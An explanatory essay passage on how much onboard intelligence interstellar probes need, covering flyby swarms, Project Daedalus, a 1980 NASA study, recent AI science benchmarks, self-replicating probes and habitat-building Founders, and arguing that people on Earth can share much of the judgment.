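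About six of the 270 probes would hit the planet, each with the energy of 1.5 kilotons of TNT. Eubanks and colleagues would use the flashes to study what the planet is made of, but they wrote in 2023 that the swarm must avoid impacts if the planet is known to have life. People on Earth would have to write that rule into the swarm's instructions.

Large numbers also make repair less important. When a probe fails, the others close the gap and the signal becomes slightly weaker. Nobody has to diagnose the fault the way engineers did for Voyager 1. But a thousand probes don't protect against a mistake they all share. If they all have the same software bug, they may all fail at the same moment, and if the planet is millions of kilometres from where the swarm is aimed, they will all miss it. Builders could reduce the risk from a shared bug by giving different groups of probes different software.

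### How much thinking fits in a gram?

Each probe has one gram for everything except its sail. The nuclear battery takes a third of that, and the cameras and the disc that holds them take another third. The computer shares about 0.14 grams with other electronics and the lasers that link the swarm. At the flyby the battery supplies six milliwatts, of which the lasers can use four.

If a chip performs a trillion operations for each joule of energy, the remaining two milliwatts allow two billion operations a second. Hein and Baxter's estimate for a human brain is 50 billion times higher. One camera taking a million one-megapixel pictures a second for ten seconds would collect ten trillion pixels, though it is doubtful that a camera could record that fast on so little power. The chip would need 83 minutes to perform a single operation on each pixel, so the probe has to record the pictures first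 and sort them later.

The swarm would have a year to choose which data to send home, and in that time it could send about 3.4 gigabytes of the terabytes it might collect. Eubanks, in a NASA summary also called *Swarming Proxima Centauri*, cites this choice as one reason the swarm needs "an extraordinary degree of autonomy". NASA funded a first phase of work on the idea in 2024, but it did not win funding for a second, according to Universe Today's *New Video Shows How Tiny Spacecraft Will "Swarm" Proxima Centauri*.

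Eubanks and colleagues propose an autonomous but narrow method for choosing which data to send. Separate programs each look for one thing, such as craters, moons or signs of technology, and score the pictures on their own probe. Neighbouring probes compare scores, then groups of neighbours do the same, until the whole swarm has one winner to transmit. Without such a method, the probes might all send similar pictures of the most obvious feature. People would decide how much each scientific goal counts, largely or entirely before launch.

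This method could miss something that nobody wrote a program to find. Programs for craters and moons, for example, would ignore an object that was neither. A more general intelligence would be useful here, but people on Earth might be able to do the job instead. The swarm could use 3% of its data for 10,000 small previews, keep the originals and wait for requests from Earth. The requests would arrive more than ten years after the flyby, when the battery would still have about three-quarters of its power and the signal reaching Earth would be about a third as strong. The probes would need less judgment of their own, but they would have to survive a decade longer than planned.

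### Project Daedalus

The designers of Project Daedalus relied on a single ship. *Project Icarus* (Long, Obousy and colleagues, 2010), a proposal for a successor, describes the final design of 1978. The ship would have reached 12% of the speed of light and flown past Barnard's Star, 5.9 light-years away, after just under 50 years. It would have carried 450 tonnes of scientific payload, including 18 smaller probes, whereas the whole Proxima swarm would weigh 3.6 kilograms.

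According to *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life, two five-metre telescopes on the ship would search for planets and work out their orbits. The ship would then send the smaller probes towards the planets, and a "semi-intelligent" computer would condense what the probes found.

People on Earth would have had time to help choose the targets. According to Damn Interesting's *The Daedalus Starship*, the telescopes would start taking pictures around halfway, and the first would reach Earth about 27 years after launch. People could send back instructions based on pictures taken until about ten years before arrival. Choosing early would also save fuel. To shift its path sideways by the distance from the Earth to the Sun, a smaller probe needs a sideways speed of 4.7 kilometres a second if it leaves the ship a year before arrival, but only about 0.5 if it leaves ten years before.

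Keeping the ship working was much harder. Centauri Dreams' *Autonomy and the Interstellar Probe* (2013) quotes two papers by T. J. Grant, a member of the team. If the ship only replaced failed parts, it would need up to 739 tonnes of spares, more than its payload. Repairing parts would reduce that to about 20 tonnes. Grant therefore gave the work to two five-tonne robots called wardens, which would act on their own unless the main computer overruled them.

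Grant expected the wardens to diagnose rare defects, reach parts that had never failed before and invent new repairs. If a beam cracked, a warden might weld a plate over it. But the plate could block access to other parts that often needed repair, so the computer would have to foresee this and choose another route or another repair. Voyager 1's engineers did something similar when they moved its code to work around a dead chip. The need for such repairs is the strongest argument for general intelligence on a flyby mission.

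The designers knew they couldn't build such a machine yet. *Space Exploration*, a chapter of a 1980 NASA study, says they expected the technology for the controlling computer and the repair systems within several decades. A 1976 report for the Sydney Sun-Herald said the team wanted a robot ship with an intelligence "almost comparable to that of man". Hein and Baxter compare a basic Explorer with existing spacecraft, which is reasonable for Daedalus's science but not for wardens that invent repairs.

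### What astronomers could settle before launch

The team chose Barnard's Star partly because an astronomer had apparently detected a giant planet there. Long and colleagues note that astronomers now consider the claim mistaken. A fixed programme written in 1978 might have sent some of the smaller probes to a planet that didn't exist. The ship's telescopes would have prevented that, and the computer wouldn't have needed to be as intelligent as a person.

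Astronomers have since found four planets at Barnard's Star, all lighter than the Earth and too hot for liquid water. Crawford (2011), in another *Project Icarus* paper, listed only two stars within 15 light-years with known planets, neither of them Barnard's Star or Proxima. But Crawford expected telescopes to find nearly all the planets in that region, and to show which had signs of life or seemed habitable, long before anyone could build such a ship.

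People could therefore decide before launch which star to visit, which planets were most worth sending a probe to and roughly where those planets would be. The ship would still have to correct its aim, look for moons and asteroids too small to see from home, and respond to clouds or flares during the flyby. Prepared rules could cover all of these tasks. But people can't use telescopes to predict which parts of the ship will break.

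On a flyby, how urgent a task is has almost nothing to do with how much intelligence it needs. During the closest third of a second, the probe can't wait for a reply, which would take a billion times longer, but it only has to hold its angle and record. A warden robot might have weeks to mend a cracked beam, but it would need many of an engineer's abilities. A mission that can't build such a robot can send a thousand cheap probes and accept the loss of most of them.

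## Does studying an unknown world need general intelligence?

A probe that brakes into orbit around another star can spend years investigating what a flyby probe could only photograph. Hein and Baxter's Explorer would follow a fixed plan during those years, while their Philosopher would devise its own investigations. *Space Exploration*, a chapter of a 1980 NASA summer study, makes the fullest early case for sending something like a Philosopher.

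### From delay to a machine that forms theories

The chapter starts from the problem that Ono and colleagues raised again in 2026. NASA explored planets through a series of missions, from a first look to a fuller survey to a detailed study. At Mars, more than ten years passed between the launch of Mariner 4, which took the first look, and the launch of the lander Viking 1 in 1975.

Signals to and from another star take years, and each new spacecraft would take decades or longer to get there. The team therefore wanted one spacecraft to do all three jobs.

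Such a craft would have to choose its landing sites and decide which equipment to send down, based on what it had just found. The leading AI programs of 1980 were expert systems, which applied rules supplied by human specialists. An expert system could choose from a stored list of hypotheses, but the team feared that gaps in the list would cause serious misjudgements, especially in another planetary system. The team concluded that the machine must be able to learn about new environments and form new hypotheses about them.

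The first half of this argument is convincing, because nobody wants to wait a century for the second mission. But a single spacecraft can consult people between the stages of its work. At Proxima, an orbiter could map a planet, send the map home and receive instructions on where to land 8.5 years later. The team's conclusion follows only if the probe has to finish sooner than that, or if people at home can't get enough information to choose well.

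### Three kinds of inference

The team took its idea of intelligence from the American Pragmatists, philosophers such as Charles Peirce and John Dewey, who held that intelligence shows only in action. It defined advanced machine intelligence as a machine's ability to independently form and revise the "patterns of order" it needs to do science and survive. A pattern of order could be a map of the terrain or a scientific law. The machine would prove its intelligence by continuing to survive and investigate "despite any environmental challenges it may encounter".

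No human scientist meets that standard if it is taken literally. In another respect, the definition requires less than general intelligence, because a machine could satisfy it while being hopeless at everything except science and survival.

The team then divided the work into three kinds of inference. The examples in the table are new, but the last column gives the team's view.

| Inference | What it does | Example | What it makes possible |
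|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | Applies existing knowledge to new data | Identifying methane from the light it absorbs | A first look |
| Inductive | Generalises from some cases to all | Finding that ice lies only in craters near the poles | Exploration too, if the built-in models suit the planet |
| Abductive | Replaces a theory that has failed | Explaining ice in a place where it should have melted | Detailed study too |

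Abduction starts when an observation contradicts a prediction. The machine lists the parts of its theory that produced the prediction, picks the one most likely to be wrong and tries to rewrite it so that the theory fits the observation. If that fails, it tries the next part. It tries changing its most basic model of the world only after everything else has failed.

An invented mission log in the same chapter gives an example. As a spacecraft approaches Saturn's moon Titan in July 2010, its measurements indicate a thick atmosphere, which ought to blur the line between day and night, but the line is sharp. The computer checks the atmosphere again and gets the same result. Later its map shows a mountain range running along the line, so it assumes that the mountains cut off the light. This inference is sensible, but the computer could make it by combining concepts it already had, without a new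 law of optics.

The log also appears to contain a mistake by its writers. The lander picks up a rock measuring 3 by 8 centimetres and records its volume as ten litres, at least fifty times too much. The computer calculates the density, and the log ends there. A real investigator would have to notice that something was wrong before taking any of the later steps.

### A rehearsal at Titan

The team proposed to try the whole system at Titan first, with a launch around the year 2000 and five years of work after arrival. An orbiter 600 kilometres up would direct two landers with rovers, about six atmospheric probes, a powered aircraft and several smaller stations. The orbiter would map Titan in increasing detail and pick out sites that were very typical or very unusual.

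Titan was far enough away to make remote control awkward, but people could still watch and intervene. Scientists would also have known enough from earlier missions to check the hypotheses the spacecraft sent back. The mission never flew, but it is still a good plan for building a Philosopher. A signal takes less than three hours to reach Saturn and return, so engineers could let the machine run alone and count how often they had to correct it.

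Much of the programme would have needed no theories. The team estimated that the orbiter might collect 90% of the information. To find unusual sites, its software would use a simple method. It would compare successive maps, mark places where a measurement changed sharply or crossed a threshold, and rank each site by how many kinds of measurement met either condition. The team wanted to test whether this method would rediscover the canyons of Mars and the crossing lines on Jupiter's moon Europa.

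### Does performance fall to zero in a strange place?

Hein and Baxter put the case for a Philosopher in mathematical form, using Π, the weighted sum of the rewards a probe can expect across environments and goals. They call the mix of environments at the target ν, and the mix in the Solar System, where the Explorer's software learned its job, ν_solsys. A similarity score, sim, equals 1 if the two mixes are identical and is lower if they differ. Their result is

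Π(Explorer) → 0 as sim(ν, ν_solsys) → 0

Under this formula, the Explorer gets closer to useless as its target gets less like the Solar System, but only because Hein and Baxter assume a reward near zero in unfamiliar conditions. They don't explain how to calculate the similarity of two planetary systems, so a mission planner can't use the formula to work out how close to useless the Explorer would be at Proxima.

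A simpler version shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that a share s of the conditions at the target resembles the training conditions. The probe earns a reward A in those conditions and B in all others, so its average is

sA + (1 − s)B

The dispute is about B, a probe's performance in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose A, its performance in familiar conditions, is 0.8, and a quarter of the conditions are familiar. If B is zero, as Hein and Baxter assume, the average is 0.2. If B is 0.4, the average is 0.5, and it would still be 0.4 if none of the conditions were familiar.

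B should be well above zero for many tasks because physics and chemistry are the same around every star.

| Task | What the software relies on | What changes at another star |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh a planet | Its pull on the probe | Nothing |
| Measure the height of a mountain | Geometry | Nothing |
| Identify a known gas | The wavelengths it absorbs | Nothing, though mixtures may be unfamiliar |
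| Forecast a storm | Models of known atmospheres | The models may need new values or new parts |
| Sort rocks by appearance | Pictures of Solar System rocks | The program may fail badly |

Hein and Baxter's assumption fits the last row, since a program that learned only from pictures can fail when the pictures change, but it doesn't fit the first three. The 1980 team made nearly the same distinction when it said that inductive inference would be enough for exploration if the built-in models represented the planet well.

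Engineers could also measure B. They could train the software without data from one world that spacecraft have visited, such as Titan, then test it on data from that world, and repeat this for every other visited world. This would be better than assuming the answer, but the test would be imperfect because the Solar System has no planet between Earth and Neptune in size, and such planets are common around other stars.

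Hein and Baxter offer the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, as one possible Philosopher. It can rewrite any part of its own program, including its goals, but only after proving that the change will raise its expected reward. Hein and Baxter conclude that its Π is at least as high as an Explorer's, but that would be true even if the machine never found a useful proof and remained an Explorer. Any proof about an unexplored planet also has to start from assumptions about that planet. If the machine wrongly assumes that the air is thick and deletes its program for landing without a parachute, it could crash even though its proof was valid.

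### Scarce data

Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* reports that Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, thinks existing AI can handle most of the flight but that exploring the target with full autonomy would take "near-human level capabilities". Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, need large sets of training data, which "will be scant in interstellar environments". Ellery doubts that anyone can go beyond a fast flyby until AI improves. He had been less definite in *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions*, slides from a 2023 talk, where he called it unclear whether AI could form and test hypotheses in an unknown environment.

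As Ellery says, nobody can collect training pictures of a planet before a probe visits it. Once in orbit, a probe would soon have more pictures than it could use, but they would be unlabeled, because no geologist would have marked which shapes are riverbeds. Software can learn what is usual on a planet and pick out what isn't without labels, as the 1980 team's method would have done.

Ellery proposes to remedy this by combining learning with written rules. In one version, engineers build the rules into a neural network before it starts to learn, to keep its later behaviour within bounds. The known laws of physics would be obvious rules to include. They would leave the network with less to learn from scarce data, but they wouldn't help it recognise a kind of landscape that nobody had imagined.

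A probe with "full autonomy" would need near-human abilities because it would have to do all the science itself. But a probe can radio its data to Earth, where people can do some of that science.

### Measure there, theorise here

Spacecraft have made surprising discoveries by taking measurements that people then interpreted. Ono and colleagues list the geysers that Voyager 2 found on Neptune's moon Triton, signs of recent geological activity on Pluto, and the plume of water that Cassini found coming from Saturn's moon Enceladus. Interpretation is rarely urgent, so it can usually wait until the data reach Earth.

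At Enceladus, too, scientists were limited more by their instruments than by a lack of theories. Cassini flew through the plume several times, but its instruments could identify only light molecules because the mission's planners hadn't expected to need more. A highly intelligent computer on board would have been limited by the same instruments. Ono and colleagues recommend adjustable instruments, such as a detector on NASA's Europa Clipper that can change the range of molecular masses it measures.

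However, people can only interpret the data that reaches them, and a radio or laser link from another star would be very slow. Suppose an orbiter at Proxima can send 1,000 bits a second, slightly more than the 900 that Eubanks and colleagues expect from their whole swarm. A black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, at 8 bits a pixel, would take 2 hours and 13 minutes to send, so the probe could send about 11 a day.

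The 1980 team expected its Titan mission to collect between 10 billion and 100 billion bits a day. At 1,000 bits a second, the probe could send home less than 1% of the lower figure and less than 0.1% of the higher one. The next table shows how long it would take to send one complete map of an Earth-sized planet, with and without compression to a tenth of the original size.

| Width of one pixel on the ground | Time to send the map | Time with compression |
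|---|---|---|
| 1 kilometre | 47 days | 5 days |
| 100 metres | 13 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 metres | 1,290 years | 129 years |

So the probe can't send everything, and something on board has to choose what to send. Whatever chooses doesn't have to be a scientist, because the probe could send the coarse map first and let people ask for the details, as with the previews from the Proxima swarm. With compression, a picture of an area 10 kilometres across, at 10 metres per pixel, takes about 13 minutes to send, so people could request more than 100 a day.

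For this to work, the probe has to keep the data until the requests arrive. At 100 billion bits a day, 8.5 years of measurements would fill 39 terabytes, about what a few ordinary hard drives hold in 2026. Memory that survives decades of radiation would be heavier and more expensive, but this is a hardware engineering problem. As long as the memory lasts, the probe can keep all of this data, and the slow link only requires it to decide what to send first.

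Hein and Baxter suggest another way to use a slow link. The probe would build a "world model", a simulation of the planetary system, and send it home so that people could run experiments on it. A good model might be far smaller than the data behind it. But it would contain only what the probe had understood, and could omit facts that didn't fit. It would be safer to also send the measurements that disagreed most with the model.

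### Events that won't wait

A geyser that erupts for an hour is a harder case, because stored pictures can't replace a measurement the probe never took. The probe has to notice the eruption and aim the right instrument while it lasts.

Most of that can be automatic. Suppose the probe sees a new cloud near the ground and has two explanations stored, a dust storm with a probability of 90% and a geyser with 10%. It then measures the ground and finds a warm spot under the cloud. Engineers have estimated before launch that a geyser would have such a spot 80% of the time and a dust storm 10%. The chance of a geyser rises to

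(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

If the rule is to use the gas detector whenever the chance of a geyser exceeds 30%, the probe uses it. The probe is testing hypotheses, but people invented both of them.

Now suppose the cloud moves against the wind, which would happen only 1% of the time under either explanation. The chance of a geyser stays at 10%, because the movement is equally unlikely under both. A program that only compared the two explanations would miss the most interesting thing about the cloud. A second rule would fix this. If an observation is very improbable under every stored explanation, the probe should point all its instruments at the phenomenon, save the results and send them home first.

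This second rule detects surprises but doesn't explain them. It will also raise false alarms. With 1,250 pictures a day and a threshold of 1%, about a dozen ordinary pictures would trigger it daily, but the link could carry them all in compressed form with plenty of time to spare.

Engineers can work out such responses before launch. *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (2025) recommends this for missions whose samples may decay within hours or days. A computer on Earth calculates the best next action for each set of probabilities that the probe might assign to its hypotheses. Operators can then check the whole policy before launch. This is bounded autonomy applied to science, and it works as long as the right explanation is among the probe's hypotheses or the sample lasts until somebody thinks of it.

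An unfamiliar substance might be breaking down in the probe's laboratory, with only enough left for one test. A good chemist would have an idea of which test to run, while a fixed policy might waste the sample. General intelligence would help here in a way that more storage could not. The probe could also look for a second sample, if the planet has one.

### How much faster would a Philosopher be?

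In science, each experiment often depends on the result of the one before. If a question takes ten such experiments and people on Earth plan them one at a time, sending the plans and results between Earth and Proxima takes 85 years. A Philosopher that needed a month for each experiment would finish in ten months.

People can shorten the wait by planning ahead. If each experiment has two possible results, a plan for the next three steps contains seven possible experiments, of which the probe carries out three. Ten steps then take four exchanges, or 34 years. People can also work on many questions at once, so the probe's instruments can always be in use. At Proxima, a Philosopher would therefore save decades on each difficult question, which is a good reason to want one but doesn't make it necessary.

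At 1,000 light-years, the same four exchanges would take 8,000 years. A probe that far away could still send home maps and measurements, but nobody on Earth could direct a connected series of experiments. If the mission is meant to follow up its own discoveries, the probe has to decide what to test next, so the 1980 argument is much stronger at that distance than at the nearest stars.

### Can machines form hypotheses now?

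Another chapter of the 1980 study, *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, judged how close AI was to the three kinds of inference. Analytic inference was the most advanced, and one expert system could identify certain ores from survey data. For induction, a Czech group's program could take the weights of five rats and their kidneys, find that the two lists were in the same order with one exception, and infer that heavier rats have heavier kidneys. AI researchers had "scarcely" touched abduction.

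That verdict is out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes.

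The proof shows that a machine can come up with ideas that experts had missed for decades. But a machine can work alone more easily in mathematics than in most fields, because it needs no instruments and can use a proof-checking program to find out whether it has succeeded.

The biological result is closer to exploration, since the agents had to find something unusual in a mass of data. But people had collected the data, and in early October nobody knew what the enzymes did. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that the researcher Mario Rodríguez Mestre called it essentially the same finding as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, though he did not allege deliberate copying. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the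 agents could do unaided.

Experiments in simulated worlds are closer to a probe's situation. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 22 simulated worlds with invented laws of motion. A model could place particles in a world and choose when to measure their movement. It then had to explain the law in words and write a program that predicted new movements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. It and the second-best model failed on worlds with hidden features, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension, mostly because they ran too few experiments.

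The 26% is the better guide for a probe, which would have no examiner to say which of five theories was right. Accurate predictions don't show that a theory is right either. GPT-5.5 predicted the movements better than Claude did but explained fewer worlds correctly, apparently because it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also found, using real data from six sciences, that a formula could fit well without being scientifically valid and that models had trouble choosing the best of several candidates.

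In those worlds, the models at least knew that they were looking for a law. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, instead put twelve models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics was different; in one room, for example, heavier objects fell more slowly. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments. GPT-6-Astra managed this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models never did.

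In one room, a red ball stopped when pushed and later started moving again by itself. GPT-6-Astra dropped its planned experiment to investigate. Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered the same kind of restart but continued with its plan. GPT-6-Astra's success rate rose to 28.6% when Yang and colleagues asked it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue. Allowing it up to 500 turns didn't help, because it still stopped after about 40.

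These rooms are harder than a real planet in one way, because gravity at Proxima will work as it does here. They are easier in other ways, because they are small, the measurements are clean and the model can repeat an experiment any number of times. Yang and colleagues tested no people, so we don't know how far the models fall short of a good physicist. Models are also improving quickly. In *DiscoverPhysics*, GPT-5.4 solved 4.5% of the worlds within five attempts, and its successor, GPT-5.5, solved 36%.

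False discoveries may be a bigger problem for a probe than missed ones. In the room where physics was normal, Yang and colleagues' automated judge rejected 36% of the reports for claiming an altered law or explaining ordinary events without enough evidence. One model classified a grey floor tile as slippery because a ball had rolled further on it, though the ball was already moving before each push. Scientists on Earth could catch such a mistake only if the probe sent its measurements along with its conclusion. At 1,000 bits a second, a page of theory takes about half a minute to send, while ten uncompressed pictures to check it against take most of a day.

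## Does a probe that builds and copies itself need general intelligence?

Hein and Baxter's Philosopher can copy itself from local material, an idea that the physicist Frank Tipler made famous in 1980 and 1981. Tipler argued that we are alone in the Galaxy because another intelligent species' self-copying probes would have reached every star by now, including the Sun. He assumed that such a species would develop a self-replicating constructor "with intelligence comparable to the human level", according to the quotation site Quotewise.

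Tipler's only support for this there is that experts expected such a machine within a century. That is a reason to think the machine is possible, but it doesn't show that copying requires it. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he again starts from a forecast of human-level programs and then imagines one in a rocket. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he defends intelligent machines against a critic who thought they were a fantasy. According to David Darling's website, Chris Boyce had already made the same assumption in a 1979 book, where he gave a self-copying probe human-level intelligence.

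Tipler's argument requires only that some machine could fill the Galaxy, and one that could do whatever people can do must have seemed a safe choice. He stipulated a level of ability that he thought would be enough and didn't need to show that a simpler machine would fail, so his argument doesn't establish the minimum.

Jonathan Katz doubted that general intelligence would be enough for a probe to copy itself. In one of the letters that Physics Today printed in 1982 under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, he wrote that if Tipler thought humans could do the job, he would have suggested sending them. A brilliant engineer alone on an asteroid couldn't make a computer chip, because on Earth that takes whole industries. However intelligent a probe is, it needs stored designs and many machines.

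The radio astronomer Frank Drake objected in the same pages that the probe's factory would have to cope with many kinds of surface, some unpredictable. Tipler agreed that planets were too unpredictable, but replied that the probe would use asteroids and comets, which he expected to find around every star. This change simplified the task and didn't require a more intelligent machine. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in *More Recent Developments*, that the machine could be "instructed by radio to make the latest devices". Under his plan, people at home could therefore do much of the designing.

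### Computers sized by weight

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a possible design for such a machine. The probe is an enlarged Daedalus that weighs 10.7 million tonnes with fuel. It flies to Barnard's Star at 12% of the speed of light, brakes into orbit around a giant planet and lands a 443-tonne "seed" on a small moon. The seed grows into a 346,000-tonne factory over 500 years, and the factory builds the next probe over another 500 years. If the seed built the probe directly, it would take 390,000 years.

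The factory's computers have to choose the moon, find ore, schedule production, organise repairs and respond to emergencies. Freitas gives their mass and power but does not say how intelligent they must be. Daedalus had ten tonnes of computers for a 450-tonne payload. Freitas supposes that his computers must be ten times as complex and that technology will be ten times better, so he keeps the same ratio of computer mass to payload mass. This gives about 10 tonnes of computers for the seed and 7,600 for the factory, however intelligent the software is.

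As Hein and Baxter point out, Freitas doesn't describe the AI that would build and copy his probe, but he gives a few hints. He writes that the Daedalus computer must be capable of "lateral thinking and intuition", which sounds like general intelligence, and that his own probe's computer must be at least ten times more complicated. He calls the mining robots only "semi-intelligent".

He is much more careful about the stored design. The seed carries six memory units, each containing a complete description of the probe and factory in nine trillion bits, or about 1.1 terabytes. To read the design, the computers compare two units and use a third to resolve any differences. Robots bury three of the units on the far side of the moon in case of disaster. Other robots, called verifiers, test samples of everything the factory makes, partly to catch mistakes by the computers.

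Freitas's figures also show that intelligence would be hard to copy. For their weight, the robots that build electronics work more than a thousand times slower than those that make ordinary parts, and they account for about 163 of the seed's 443 tonnes. The processors for Hein and Baxter's human-level computer would weigh four times as much as the seed's main computer, and every new probe would need another set.

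### Following a design and making one

By 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann had proposed a general scheme for a machine that builds other machines. *From Idea to Reality* traces it to Alan Turing's theoretical computer, which reads instructions and writes symbols. Von Neumann's machine reads instructions and assembles parts:

instructions + constructor → product

If the instructions describe the constructor itself, the product is a second constructor. That one can't build anything until it has instructions too, so the parent also copies the instructions and hands them over. In Hein and Baxter's notation, machine A copies the instructions I, and machine B builds both machines:

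I + A → I

I + B → A + B

Neither machine has to understand what it builds. Tipler called his machine a "universal constructor", but "universal" refers to the range of things it could build if given the instructions. A machine that only has to copy itself doesn't need that range. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote the researcher McMullin's remark that universality is "absurdly overkill" for this purpose.

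Hein and Baxter add a designing machine, C, which writes the instructions:

C → I

Given some aluminium and the requirement for an airtight space, a probe might propose a hull, simulate it and build a small prototype. This takes more ability than following a plan, but how much more depends on the change to the plan. A simple program can calculate how thick a hull must be, but realising that a cave would do instead takes a broader understanding of what the hull is for.

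Bacteria copy themselves without intelligence. Freitas and Merkle note that life on Earth copied itself for about 3.5 billion years before human-level intelligence appeared. They conclude that a replicator needs far less memory and computing power than an AI, and that the first artificial replicators will probably carry no AI. So far, AI has come first, though they thought it likely that people would build useful replicators long before an AI. A general AI model has planned drives on Mars, but nobody has built a machine that turns rock into a copy of itself.

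Bacteria get more help copying themselves than a probe would. A bacterium absorbs ready-made molecules from its surroundings, while a probe has to start with rock. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse argued in 1967 that a replicator's autonomy depends on how much its surroundings must supply. A bacterium also has a much shorter design, which evolved over billions of years. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* has about nine million bits of genetic information, a millionth of what Freitas's probe carries.

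Bacteria also fail in enormous numbers, but when one lands in the wrong place and dies, its relatives elsewhere carry on. A single probe has no such backup, so when it meets conditions that don't suit its design, it has to adapt, get help or fail.

### The wrong ore

Freitas's factory has to process 3,860 kilograms of ore a second for 500 years. About two-thirds of this, 2,540 kilograms a second, is for molybdenum, a heat-resistant metal. He assumes that the moon contains 1.6 parts per million of it. Suppose the probe finds only a tenth of that. It must then process ten times as much ore for molybdenum, and the total compared with the plan is

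(1,320 + 25,400) / 3,860 = 6.9

The simplest response is to use a process that tolerates many kinds of ore. If the refineries can handle poorer rock, they can just process more of it, and the new probe takes 3,460 years instead of 500. A larger factory would be quicker. Freitas and Merkle give the seed's doubling time as 53.7 years, so it could grow another 6.9 times in about 150 years and then build the probe in 500. The program only has to measure the ore and keep the factory growing until its output is high enough. (For walls and floors, Hein and Baxter suggest sintering, which fuses powdered rock by heating it. The composition matters little, but the product may be weaker.)

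The probe could also switch to a stored alternative design. Niobium also resists heat, and at Freitas's figure of 0.5 parts per million it would now be three times as common as molybdenum. If the same mass of niobium could replace the molybdenum, the new probe would take 1,220 years to build, or about 570 with a larger factory. To make the switch, the program has to compare the ore with a list, but somebody must have prepared the niobium design before launch.

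If nobody planned for a molybdenum shortage, the probe can send a question home. A probe at Barnard's Star would wait about 12 years for a reply. The factory needs only about 54 tonnes of molybdenum, compared with 64,000 for the next probe, so the shortage matters little until the factory is finished. That gives people nearly 500 years to answer, enough for about forty exchanges, and they can build and test a new part at home first.

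The last possibility is to redesign the part on the spot. A program that swaps one metal for another and recalculates the thickness could be quite narrow. But if the new metal makes the engine heavier, the probe will need stronger supports and more fuel, which needs larger tanks. If no metal on the moon will do, the probe may need a different kind of engine, and designing one would take the abilities of an engineering team.

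| Response | Time to get a design | Time to build the next probe | Intelligence on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process more ore | None | 3,460 years, or 650 with a larger factory | Measuring and following a rule |
| Use a stored niobium design | None | 1,220 years, or 570 with a larger factory | Choosing from a list |
| Ask home for a design | 12 years or more, while the factory grows | Same as above if the answer is niobium | Reporting the problem, carrying out new instructions |
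| Redesign on the spot | Perhaps a few years | Same as above if the answer is niobium | From a narrow design program to an engineering team |

At Barnard's Star, redesigning on the spot saves almost no time, because the factory takes so much longer to build than a message from Earth takes to arrive. Exponential growth also makes up for a lack of ingenuity. A machine that can only make itself bigger finishes 80 years later than one that can work out how to use niobium.

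A shortage is easy to diagnose, though, because one measurement reveals it. It would be harder if an unfamiliar mineral spoiled the chemicals in the refineries and the computers detected only that output was falling. Finding the cause might take ten successive experiments, or about 120 years if people at home directed them, and the factory might not be able to grow in the meantime. A good chemist on board would save more than a century, but the mission could survive without one if the machines still work after sitting idle that long.

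### The Founder

Copying a probe at least repeats something people have already built and tested, but the Founder has to design habitats for a particular place, build them and check that they work. The colonists might arrive later in a very large ship, or the Founder might raise them from embryos.

Hein and Baxter think near-term technology could probably mine a known body and build simple frames. They consider a habitat harder because it involves more kinds of work and its parts affect each other in unexpected ways, which calls for improvisation and creativity. The habitat also has to be safe. Doing most things well isn't enough, because in their formula for general intelligence the Founder earns a reward close to the maximum only if it meets strict safety conditions.

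Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, illustrates the problem. Eight people moved in during 1991, and over the next sixteen months the oxygen in the air fell from 21% to about 14%. Microbes in the rich soil were using more oxygen than the plants produced, and the concrete was absorbing the carbon dioxide that would have made the cause obvious. All the materials were behaving normally. People outside pumped in more oxygen, and scientists worked out the cause. A probe at Proxima with a similar problem could not get advice from Earth within sixteen months.

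Changing a whole planet is harder still. A builder can test a habitat on a small scale but has no second copy of a planet to test on, and some changes can't be undone. Some changes also reinforce themselves. For example, if warming melts bright ice and exposes darker ground, the ground absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice.

These difficulties are a good reason to have general intelligence somewhere in the project, but much of it can be on Earth. If Biosphere 2 had been empty, nobody would have been in danger. A Founder could build a small sealed chamber with soil and microbes, run it for several years and send the measurements to Earth. If people there approved, it could add plants, then animals, and then build at full size. At Proxima, ten stops for permission would add 85 years, which is less than a fifth of the length of a 500-year project.

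A machine that copies its own equipment can also run many tests. Suppose it runs ten identical habitats for 30 years, or 300 habitat-years, without a serious failure. If such failures happened once per 100 habitat-years on average, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. The test wouldn't reveal a seal that always fails after 40 years, so the habitats should run for considerably longer than 40 years before anybody depends on them.

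Permission from home can even be physically necessary. Hein and Baxter suggest that the Founder might carry cells but receive the colonists' DNA as data, which it would turn into DNA on arrival, because the data would be up to date and would avoid damage on the journey. With this design, the Founder also couldn't create anyone until people at home had seen the test results and sent the data.

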